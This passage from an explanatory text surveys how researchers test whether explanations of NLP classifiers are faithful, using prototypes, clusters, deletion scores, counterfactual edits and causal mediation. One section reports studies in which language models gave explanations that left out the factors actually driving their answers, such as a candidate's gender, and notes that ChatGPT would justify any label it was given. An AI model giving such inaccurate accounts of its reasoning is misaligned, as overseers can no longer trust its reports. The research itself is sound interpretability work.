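Prototype classifiers are closer to a strict chain. A *prototype* is a point in the embedding space that serves as a typical example, and the classifier predicts a text's class from the text's similarity to each prototype. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz et al., 2023) assigns each prototype to a class and periodically moves it to the nearest training sentence of that class. The prototypes stay fixed for the last three rounds of training, so each one is exactly the embedding of a training sentence that a user can read.

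Their best measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is

sim(u, v) = Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√(Σ wᵢuᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢvᵢ²))

The weights wᵢ are learned and never negative. They let the classifier ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task, and with BERT embeddings they raised accuracy on AG News from 78.67 to 86.13 percent. They also change which texts count as similar. Suppose the first number of an embedding reflects sentiment and the second reflects the subject. A complaint about soup at (1, 3) and a complaint about parking at (1, −3) have a similarity of −0.8 if both numbers are weighted equally, but a similarity of 1 if the weights are 1 and 0.

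Something like this seems to happen in the paper's film review examples. Two quite different unfavourable reviews have the same most important prototype, which begins "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". Two favourable reviews, one praising the direction and cast and the other calling the film hilarious, both match a prototype about a "bright, intelligent, and humanly funny film". The matches are part of the computation, but the user learns little from them beyond the predicted class.

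Fanconi and colleagues also highlight words after the model makes its prediction. They delete up to ten words, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the similarity most, and display the smallest set that accounts for 75 percent of the total fall. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.90 percentage points on average, compared with 19.12 points for a version of Lei and colleagues' rationale model. Keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 2.63 points, compared with 5.81 for the rationale model. These results are evidence that the words matter, but they are also expected, because the method picks words by deleting them and the prediction depends on the similarities. The highlighting doesn't explain why a word moves the embedding towards a prototype, and Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder is still a black box.

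Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, apply the idea to phrases. Their system, ProtoLens, selects a span of the text for each prototype, measures how similar the two are, and uses logistic regression to predict the class from these similarities. Training pulls each prototype towards the average embedding of three nearby sentences. The user reads these three sentences, although the prototype is not itself a training sentence.

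In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer who likes disaster films came across this one while changing channels and "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". ProtoLens matched that phrase, with a similarity of 0.676, to a prototype whose sentences include "I had to force myself to sit through it", and counted the match as evidence that the review was negative. The phrase expresses no reluctance, but the match may still accurately describe the last step, like the mistaken score for the new waiter in the first section.

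The evidence for ProtoLens consists of such examples and its accuracy. It classified 90.3 percent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 84.6 percent for MPNet, a language model without prototypes, and 88.6 percent for a version of ProtoLens that did not pull the prototypes towards real sentences. Wei and Zhu write that pulling the prototypes towards real sentences keeps them semantically faithful, but accuracy can't show that. They did not test how deleting the selected spans or changing the similarities affects the prediction.

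### Clusters that a language model describes

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) explains classifiers that have no prototypes. Its method, LACOAT, collects the embeddings that a trained classifier computes for its training texts and groups them into several hundred clusters. For a new text, it uses gradients to find the tokens that most influence the prediction, and a second classifier assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. ChatGPT then receives the text with some members of the cluster and describes what they have in common. The original classifier doesn't use the clusters or the descriptions to make its predictions.

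Each of these steps can introduce errors. In the last layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, for instance, the second classifier picked the right cluster for only 68 percent of held-out embeddings.

In that layer, the most influential token is a special one whose embedding represents the whole text, so the clusters there are groups of whole texts. Most clusters also consist mainly of texts from a single class. For a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, 95 percent of the clusters had at least 90 percent of their members in the same class, either favourable or unfavourable.

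Yu and colleagues did not tell ChatGPT the predicted label, because they had noticed it would justify any label they gave it, right or wrong. This precaution can't do much when the cluster consists of unfavourable reviews, because the examples make the label obvious. In one case, BERT had mistaken an unfavourable sentence for a favourable one, and ChatGPT found no clear relation between the sentence and its cluster. When Yu and colleagues replaced "laughing" with "kidding", the prediction became correct, LACOAT assigned the sentence to a different cluster, and ChatGPT explained that the sentences all expressed negative opinions and criticism. That explanation was sensible, but it would not help anyone find the word that had reversed the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) warns of the same problem with image classifiers, where a plausible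 description may not reflect the evidence the model used.

Yu and colleagues tested LACOAT's faithfulness with an experiment, which is better evidence than human ratings. They averaged the embeddings in a cluster, subtracted this average from the embedding of a new text in that cluster, and reran the RoBERTa classifier's prediction. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

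| Task | Predictions changed by subtracting the cluster average | Predictions changed by subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Natural language inference | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The classifier clearly relies on something in the cluster average. Whether that is the theme ChatGPT described depends on how the last layer arranges the texts.

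### Why neighbours share a prediction

The last step of most classifiers is linear, so they can classify the training texts correctly only if training moves the embeddings of favourable and unfavourable texts to opposite sides of a boundary. A text's nearest neighbours are then nearly always on its own side and get the same prediction, whatever feature the classifier used to separate the texts.

Suppose a classifier has learned the shortcut from the first section, where the word "bill" means a low rating. Its embedding of each review has two numbers. The first is −2 if the review contains "bill" and 2 if it doesn't. The second is positive for reviews about food and negative for reviews about service. The classifier makes an unfavourable prediction whenever the first number is negative.

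| Review | Embedding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the bill was huge. | (−2, 1) | unfavourable |
| The waiter was rude and got the bill wrong. | (−2, −1) | unfavourable |
| The dumplings were superb. | (2, 1) | favourable |
| The staff were kind. | (2, −1) | favourable |

All four predictions are right. A plot of many such reviews would show complaints on the left and praise on the right, with food above service. The classifier places a new review, "The noodles were burnt and the bill came late", at (−2, 0.8). This is 0.2 from the cold soup review, 1.8 from the rude waiter review, and at least 4 from the favourable reviews. Showing the nearest neighbour as an explanation would suggest that the new review is unfavourable because it resembles a complaint about bad food.

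If the customer had written only "The noodles were burnt", the embedding would be (2, 0.8). The prediction would be favourable, and the nearest neighbour would be the review that calls the dumplings superb. The burnt noodles did not affect the class. A prototype classifier with the four reviews as its prototypes would have the same fault, even though its predictions would come from the displayed similarities.

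The example also shows another way to interpret LACOAT's result. The food-complaint cluster's average is (−2, 1), and subtracting it from the burnt-noodles review leaves (0, −0.2), which is on the boundary between the classes. Subtracting the service-complaint cluster's average, (−2, −1), leaves (0, 1.8), which is also on the boundary. Both subtractions set the first number, which determines the class, to zero, so the cluster's theme makes no difference. On the film reviews, accuracy after the subtraction was 56 percent, not far above guessing, which is what we would expect if the subtraction had mainly erased the class.

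The random vectors are a weak control for this purpose. RoBERTa's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 4 percent of its length along any given direction, including the one that separates the classes. The average of another cluster from the same class would be a stronger control. If it changed as many predictions, the description of the original cluster would explain very little.

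*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a framework for scoring prototype explanations, rates an explanation as correct to the extent that the model gives the same output for a text as for its prototype. The burnt noodles and the cold soup would get a nearly perfect score.

### The edge of MIL-BERT's plot

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so researchers have to reduce them to two before plotting them. They often use UMAP, which is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Cadigan and colleagues used it to compare the excerpts that MIL-BERT selects with the rest. They plotted every excerpt from 15 news sources by its three scores, one for each class of political bias. The selected excerpts lay at the outer edge of each source's group.

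The selected excerpts would be at the edge whatever the scores measured, because MIL-BERT selects the highest scorers for each class. If someone gave every excerpt three random numbers and selected the highest, those excerpts would be at the edge too. Cadigan and colleagues write that the pattern is as expected. It confirms that the selection rule works as intended, but it can't show that the selected excerpts are politically biased or even informative.

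The plot also has a tight group for each source. Cadigan and colleagues mention that the model may have detected a consistent political outlook in each source, but also that the groups may come from overlap between excerpts. Neighbouring excerpts share three quarters of their text, so they should get similar scores. The paper's UMAP setting preserves only two neighbours per point, and for many excerpts those will be the overlapping ones.

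### Keywords that agree with the model

Words can form clusters as well. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, wanted something more stable than attention weights on a single text, so they added the weights up over all the training texts. The score of a word for a class is

score = A / (F + 1,000)

where A is the total attention that the word receives in texts the model assigns to that class, and F is how often the word occurs in the training texts. In one version of their model, several attention units also sort the keywords into concepts such as occupations or sports leagues.

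Shi and colleagues call the results causal relationships between keywords and predictions. To check them, they built a second classifier from the scores. It takes the five words with the most attention in a text, adds a constant to their scores, multiplies the scores for each class and picks the class with the highest product. Its predictions matched the original model's on 84 to 86 percent of texts, which they take as proof that the keywords matter to the predictions.

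This result again shows agreement, which the design of the check makes likely. The scores come from the model's own predictions, so the second classifier has in effect learned which words accompany which prediction. Suppose "bill" causes a model to predict unfavourable ratings, but "waiter" gets most of the attention in the same reviews. The second classifier would rely on "waiter" and still agree with the model nearly every time.

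Disagreement between the two classifiers could serve as a warning that a prediction needs checking. On news articles, one of the BERT models was wrong 4.7 percent of the time when the second classifier agreed with it and 21.6 percent of the time when it did not.

### Readable clusters unrelated to the label

In LACOAT the clusters matched the classes closely. Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, report almost the opposite. Their classifier estimates how probable a text x would be if it belonged to class y and to one of ten latent clusters c. It then picks the class with the highest value of

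p(y) × Σ p(c) × p(x | c, y)

where the sum runs over all ten clusters. No one tells the model what the clusters should contain.

Ding and Gimpel trained it on 1,000 AG News texts per class and read through the ten clusters. Eight had a recognisable theme, such as future tense, past tense, place names, dates, sums of money or web links. Yet the four classes (world, sport, business, and science and technology) were almost equally common in every cluster. Someone who saw the cluster of place names next to the prediction "world" would probably think the place names explained the prediction, although the cluster contained about as many sports reports as world news reports.

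The formula partly explains this. The probability of a cluster doesn't depend on the class, and the model already has y to represent the class, so c is more useful for representing other properties of the text. Adding clusters still raised accuracy, from 84.0 to 86.1 percent with 1,000 training texts per class and from 68.7 to 78.5 percent with 100. They presumably help by changing how much each word counts. The word "million", for instance, may be weaker evidence for business in a text from the money cluster, where such words are common in every class. So a cluster can influence a prediction without favouring any class, and its name alone doesn't show how.

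### A neuron for song titles

The themes may depend on which texts a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of single numbers, or neurons, in BERT's final-layer sentence embeddings. They listed the sentences with the highest values for each neuron, which is also how many researchers find names for concepts. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to descriptions of historical events that began with a date, and in novels, to people taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

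They then showed annotators lists of ten sentences without telling them how each list had come about.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 80% |
| Highest values in a random direction | 82% |
| Random choice | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary weighted sum of all the neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything, but random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be close to each other and so have something in common. The crowdworkers who matched CB-LLM's concept names with its top-scoring texts were judging the same kind of list.

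The patterns also changed with the collection of text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Some directions have a more stable meaning. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less common as the neuron's value rose, but only 1.9 percent did so in all four collections. A developer who names a cluster or a neuron from film reviews should check the name on other texts before relying on it.

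### Hypotheses and data errors

Bolukbasi and colleagues made good use of a plot in the same study. They suspected that the four collections occupied different regions of the embedding space, which would explain why the patterns changed. A UMAP plot of about 625,000 sentences showed a separate group for each collection. Because UMAP can distort distances, they tested the idea by training a linear classifier on the original embeddings, which separated the collections with high accuracy. Their claim was only about where the embeddings lie, which a plot can at least illustrate, and not about what causes a prediction.

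Plots and keyword lists can also expose mistakes in the data. Shi and colleagues found that the top keywords for business news included "boston" and "massachusetts". One of their examples, an article about an investment firm, ends with a notice that the full story is available to subscribers of bostonglobe.com. They checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. The keywords for favourable film reviews included 7, 8 and 9, because many reviewers give a mark out of ten in the text.

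Neither discovery required the keywords to be faithful, since anyone can confirm such errors by reading the training texts. To test whether the classifier relies on the word "Boston", a developer could instead delete it from some business articles and compare the new predictions with the old ones.

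## Testing explanations by editing the text

Researchers often test an explanation by editing the text, without changing the classifier, and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation would lead a user to expect. Deleting "Boston" from a few articles is a small example. These tests don't require access to the classifier's internals, so they also work on commercial models.

### Removing the rationale, or everything else

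DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They also defined two scores for whether a rationale influenced a prediction:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts for the full text. Removing a good rationale should lower p a lot, and keeping only the rationale should lower it little or not at all. A good rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

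Suppose a classifier averages the four sentence scores of the two-star review (+0.9, −0.8, −0.3 and −0.6) and converts the average a into a probability of (1 − a)/2 that the review is unfavourable. The average is −0.2, so the probability is 0.60. If the rationale consists of the sentences about the wait and the bill, removing them leaves an average of +0.3 and a probability of 0.35. Keeping only those two sentences gives an average of −0.7 and a probability of 0.85.

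| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait and bill | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| wait | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| new waiter | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| dumplings | 0.78 | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.55 |

The sentence about the waiter scores well on sufficiency, but removing it has little effect, because any sentence with a negative score is enough for an unfavourable verdict. Citing only the wait gives better sufficiency than citing both the wait and the bill, but lower comprehensiveness, because the bill remains in the text when the wait is removed. Either score can therefore be misleading on its own.

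Many methods give every word a score instead of selecting a rationale. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows their figures for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The second column shows how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked. LIME, one of the methods, repeatedly removes random words and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions.

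| Source of word scores | Match with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Among the non-random methods, comprehensiveness was lowest for the method that agreed best with people and highest for the one that agreed least. This shows that plausible explanations need not be faithful, though LIME has an advantage in a deletion test because it finds its words by deleting them. On fact-checking claims, attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two scores to selector-predictor models, which they considered faithful by construction, but the codes that such models can learn show that they are not always faithful.

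These scores are suitable for comparing explanations of one classifier, but not for comparing classifiers. The averaging classifier can't score above 0.55 for comprehensiveness on the two-star review, because deleting sentences can't make the text more favourable than the dumplings sentence alone. A classifier that started at 0.99 could score much higher without a better explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the limits depend on how a model works inside, and argues that many published comparisons between models may be misleading. It proposes rescaling the scores by each model's limits, which takes a lot of computing.

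Deletion is still a standard way to test explanations of large language models. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which answered yes-or-no questions about long contracts and scientific papers. Ordinary LIME, which spread 1,000 trial deletions over thousands of words, scored 0, meaning that deleting the words it ranked highest had no measurable effect. When a smaller model first narrowed the text to the relevant part, the average score for GPT-4o rose to 0.481 on contracts and 0.287 on papers.

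### Texts with holes in them

The main objection to these scores is that deleting or masking words produces texts unlike any in the training data. A classifier's confidence may fall because the text is odd rather than because evidence was removed. The problem is worse for words than for sentences. Deleting whole sentences can leave a plausible review, such as "The dumplings were superb. Our waiter was new", while deleting individual words can leave "The were. But we an for a".

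Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more carefully. They argue that, for one trained model, the edit clearly caused the change in output, since only the text changed. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then tests it by masking the word. The mask never appeared in training, so the output depends largely on the designer's settings and the random numbers with which training began. Every word's importance is then measured against that arbitrary output.

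They responded by adding a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but most of its words missing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points.

The explanation scores also changed, with the best method's comprehensiveness falling from 0.73 to 0.48 on questions about a passage and from 0.38 to 0.24 on fact-checking claims. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that odd inputs make good scores easier to get. That is probably part of the reason, but a model that has learned to classify fragments should also be better at using whatever evidence remains, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the oddness of the inputs had no effect.

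Another reply is to retrain the classifier after each round of masking. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) masked the words that a method ranked highest, trained a new model on the masked texts, and repeated the process. If the method ranked the words correctly, the new model should do worse than one trained on randomly masked texts. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, they found no general ranking of methods, because faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. However, retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one that made the predictions.

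Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore returned to training on damaged texts. They left half of each training batch intact. In the other half, they masked a random share of the words, from none to all. Trained this way, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on ordinary texts across 16 datasets, though it needed up to about twice as much training.

They also checked whether masked texts were still odd inputs for the new classifiers. When every word is masked, a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary classifiers did worse than that, but the new ones reached that level. In a statistical test on the classifiers' internal values, masked texts also counted as normal for the new models, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

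They then compared explanation methods by masking the highest-ranked words step by step and recalculating the ranking each time. On film-review sentences, masking the words that gradients ranked highest lowered performance by an average of 12.2 points more than masking random words. The difference was 51.6 points when words were ranked by masking each one in turn and measuring the effect, and 56.4 when a search looked directly for the most damaging order. One gradient-based method scored −3.7, which is worse than a random ranking. The search scored highest partly because it optimises the quantity that the test measures.

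This answers the objection well for a developer willing to deploy the specially trained model, but it doesn't help with a classifier already in use.

### Good scores from random explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how much comprehensiveness and sufficiency can depend on texts that no user would submit. It extends a classifier with a detector trained to distinguish complete texts, rationales alone, and texts with their rationales removed. Complete texts go to the original classifier. The detector sets the probability of the predicted class to 1 for a rationale alone and to 0 for a text without its rationale.

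Predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the detector. Ordinary classifiers presumably have no deliberately added detector, but anyone who selects classifiers by these scores could end up favoring ones that contain something similar. According to the paper, the replies to the objection are also doubtful, because making damaged texts familiar doesn't in itself show that the scores measure the quality of an explanation.

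### Rewriting one concept

Instead of deleting text, a researcher can rewrite the review so that one thing is different and it still reads naturally. "But we waited an hour for a table" might become "And we got a table at once", while the comments about the dumplings, the waiter and the bill stay the same. The result is a *counterfactual*, the text the customer would have written if that part of the evening had gone differently. This avoids unnatural inputs and lets researchers test concepts, such as the quality of the service, that aren't tied to particular words.

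For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed the sentiment about the food, service, ambience or noise to positive, negative or unknown, and left the rest alone. The collection contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people labelled each text and gave it a star rating, and in 99 percent of the edits the majority found the intended change.

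The effect of a concept on one prediction is then a subtraction:

effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

Both outputs are lists of class probabilities, so the effect is a list too. Averaging over many pairs gives the general effect of a concept. The table compares the average change in people's star ratings with the change in BERT's predicted ratings.

| Change from negative to positive | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
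|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The service described in a review changes BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars, nearly half a star more than the 0.98 by which it changes people's ratings. A faithful explanation of BERT has to use 1.42, even though 0.98 describes restaurant reviews better.

To test an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues applied it to the original review to estimate the effect of an edit, then measured how far the estimate was from the real effect. In the averaging classifier, for instance, changing the score for the wait from −0.8 to +0.8 lowers the probability of "unfavourable" from 0.60 to 0.40. A method that estimated a fall of 0.05 would be off by 0.15.

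They compared six published methods with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the aspects that the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's prediction for that review instead. To estimate the effect of better service, for example, it might compare a review that praises the food and criticises the service with a different customer's review that praises both. The baseline was the best overall at estimating both the direction and the size of the effects. Two of the published methods matched it on at least one measure, and the others were worse on all of them. This is a poor result for methods meant to explain such effects, even though the comparison was not quite equal. The baseline was given predicted labels for every aspect and the change to estimate, while several of the methods had neither.

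### Language models as editors

Paying people to rewrite reviews is slow, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. The model receives a review, the concept to change, and a list of concepts to keep fixed. Keeping them fixed matters because good restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, so a method that relies on correlations could attribute to the food an effect that comes from the service.

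They also proposed a minimum standard called *order-faithfulness*. If an explanation ranks the food above the noise, changing the food must have the larger effect on the classifier. Explanations based on counterfactuals meet this standard as long as the edited texts are right on average, but any method based only on observed data fails it in some cases. On CEBaB, edits by language models gave the best explanations. Gat and colleagues also developed a method that searches for similar existing reviews, which was less accurate but up to 1,000 times faster.

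Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *LIBERTy*. They suspect that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit much as crowdworkers do, making the smallest change that works. If so, CEBaB partly measures how closely a model's edits resemble those of crowdworkers.

They build their own datasets without editors, starting from rules for how concepts influence one another, such as how an applicant's gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a text from the resulting values, a fictional author's background and a template. To make the counterfactual, they change one value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author, template and fixed settings. The datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants.

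The table shows averages over three datasets and five explained models, including GPT-4o. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which a method ranks two effects correctly, so guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar texts, found by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Texts with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
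| Similar texts, found by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Searching an existing collection for similar texts worked best, as the simple baseline had on CEBaB. For ranking effects, edits by a language model were no better than guessing. Even the best method had a much lower order-faithfulness on GPT-4o (0.70) than on the small DeBERTa classifier (0.88).

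Part of the reversal may come from measuring a different effect. In these datasets, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, because the rules link the two. An editor has to guess how the education would change, and a reasonable guess can differ from the rules. A small edit that leaves education alone is the better test of whether a classifier reacts to gender itself.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model reacts to a concept. They conclude that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which had no training on these tasks, react less to race, gender and age, probably because their developers trained them to. This fits the job applications, where GPT-4o reacted less to race (0.417) than DeBERTa did (0.715). But in the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any other model tested.

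### Explanations that language models write themselves

A language model can also explain its own answer in words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations mention the concepts that affect the answer. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question to change or remove them one at a time. The researchers asked the tested model each version 50 times. For each concept, they measured how much the edit shifted the model's answers and how often its explanations cited the concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so the best score is 1.

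| Model | Questions about social stereotypes | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With only 30 questions per task, the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the oldest model may lead by chance. The individual cases are more convincing. Asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 picked the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender. In a medical question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answers, but never the patient's mental state, which had the largest effect (0.32).

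Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes editing mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. The editing problem that Toker and colleagues found may therefore affect these scores too. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the figures are evidence about the method and a kind of failure rather than about current products.

### Two classifiers that no edit can tell apart

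All of these tests show that a passage or concept affects the output, but none shows that the effect passes through the displayed local label.

Suppose classifier A averages the four sentence scores of the two-star review, as before. Classifier B displays the same four scores, but its prediction comes from a separate network that reads the text directly and has learned to match A's output on every possible text. Deleting the sentences about the wait and the bill lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.35 in both classifiers. Rewriting the sentence about the wait to describe a prompt welcome changes its displayed score from −0.8 to +0.8 and lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40 in both. A and B have identical comprehensiveness, sufficiency and concept effects, although only A uses the scores to make its prediction.

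The same applies to explanations in words. If a model's explanation mentions the vital signs and editing them changes its answers, then the vital signs do affect the answers. The model may still not have reached its answer through the reasoning in the explanation.

Edits can, however, prove that a side path exists. In a strict chain, the prediction can't change while all the labels stay the same. Suppose a developer replaces "The bill was wrong" with "The total was wrong", and the verdict changes to favourable while all four displayed scores stay exactly the same. The edit must have affected the verdict through something other than the scores, so this one example is enough to prove there is a side path. Failing to find such an edit proves little, because B would pass every test of this kind. To tell B from A, the developer has to keep the text fixed and change a score.

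## Testing explanations by changing the intermediate values

Anyone with access to a classifier's code can change a score without changing the text. They run the classifier on a review, overwrite the score, let the remaining steps run as usual, and compare the new prediction with the old one. Suppose they change the score for the hour's wait from −0.8 to +0.8 in classifiers A and B. The probability of "unfavourable" falls from 0.60 to 0.40 in A, which averages its scores, but stays at 0.60 in B, which only displays them.

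### Total, mediated and direct effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the usual definitions of both kinds of effect. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In a text classifier, an edit to the text corresponds to the drug and the local label to the aspirin.

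Let Z(x) be the label that the model computes from text x, and let Y(x, z) be its output when the text is x and someone sets the label to z. For an edit that turns x into x′,

total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

mediated effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))

The mediated effect, which Pearl calls indirect, is the change in the output when the old text is paired with the new text's label. The direct effect is the change when the new text is paired with the old label, so it measures the part of the edit's influence that doesn't pass through the label. If the edit replaces the hour's wait with a prompt welcome, the effects on the probability of "unfavourable" are as follows.

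| Classifier | Total | Mediated by the score | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which averages the scores | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| B, which only displays them | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that researchers can run a neural network on the same text under any conditions. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5 percent and "she" 2.4 percent.

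To find the parts of the model responsible for such differences, the researchers kept the original sentence and gave individual components the values they would have had after the edit. In one set of sentences, where "she" or "he" could refer to either of two workers, changing 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads (the units that compute its attention weights) had as much effect as changing all of them.

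### A label that always agrees and hardly matters

Suppose a model computes the log-odds that a review is favourable as

L = 0.4z + 2.0g

and turns them into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). Here z is the displayed label and g is a side path. Each is +1 for praise and −1 for a complaint, and in every real review the two have the same value. The label therefore agrees with the prediction every time.

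| Label z | Side path g | Log-odds | Probability of favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2.4 | 0.083 |
| +1 | −1 | −1.6 | 0.168 |
| −1 | +1 | +1.6 | 0.832 |
| +1 | +1 | +2.4 | 0.917 |

For a complaint, changing only the label raises the probability from 0.083 to 0.168, while changing only the side path raises it to 0.832. Turning a complaint into praise raises the log-odds by 4.8 in total, with 0.8 coming through the label and 4.0 through the side path. The label carries a sixth of the effect and never decides the class, even though agreement is 100 percent.

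The two parts add up to the total because the formula is linear. Effects on probabilities often don't add up this way. If the model also added a constant of 2.4 to the log-odds, the four probabilities would be 0.500, 0.690, 0.982 and 0.992. The mediated effect would be 0.190 and the direct effect 0.482, which together exceed the total of 0.492. Once the side path has raised the probability close to 1, the label can raise it only slightly more.

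Pearl shows that the two effects always add up to the total if researchers measure one of them with the other change already made. With g already at +1, changing the label from −1 to +1 adds only 0.010, and 0.482 + 0.010 is 0.492. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) measures the mediated effect this way, and in log-odds. The same label can have an effect of 0.190 or 0.010 on the probability, so a reported effect means little without its starting point and scale.

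A model without a side path behaves quite differently. In the earlier review about the soup, the staff and the illness, the weighted sum was

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.40

Raising the third sentence's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, with the weights fixed, raises the prediction from 0.40 to 0.88 and makes it favourable. This increase equals the sentence's weight times the change in its label probability. In MILNET, rewriting that sentence could also change the attention weights, and this part of the effect would count as direct.

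### A label that matters can still have the wrong name

These tests cover only the step from the label to the prediction. Suppose a classifier has a score called "long wait" that actually responds to the word "hour". A review that says "The chef chatted with us for an hour" gets a high score and an unfavourable prediction. If the developer sets the score to zero, the prediction becomes favourable, just as it would if the score measured waiting. Renaming the score "parking" would not change any of the results. Concept scores with leakage also pass these tests because the prediction does depend on them.

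A label's name describes what the label responds to in the text, so checking the name requires editing the text. Deleting a complaint about waiting should lower the label's score, but deleting the mention of the chef's hour should not. These edits show what affects the label, while changing the label's value directly shows how it affects the classifier's output. A developer needs both tests because neither can rule out a misleading display on its own.

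### Flipping and shuffling

The simplest test is to flip one local label, apply the aggregation rule again, and check whether the model's prediction matches the rule's new answer. It makes sense to count only the flips that change the rule's answer, since a model whose predictions don't depend on its labels would pass all the others. In the model with the side path, the prediction doesn't match the rule's new answer after any of these flips.

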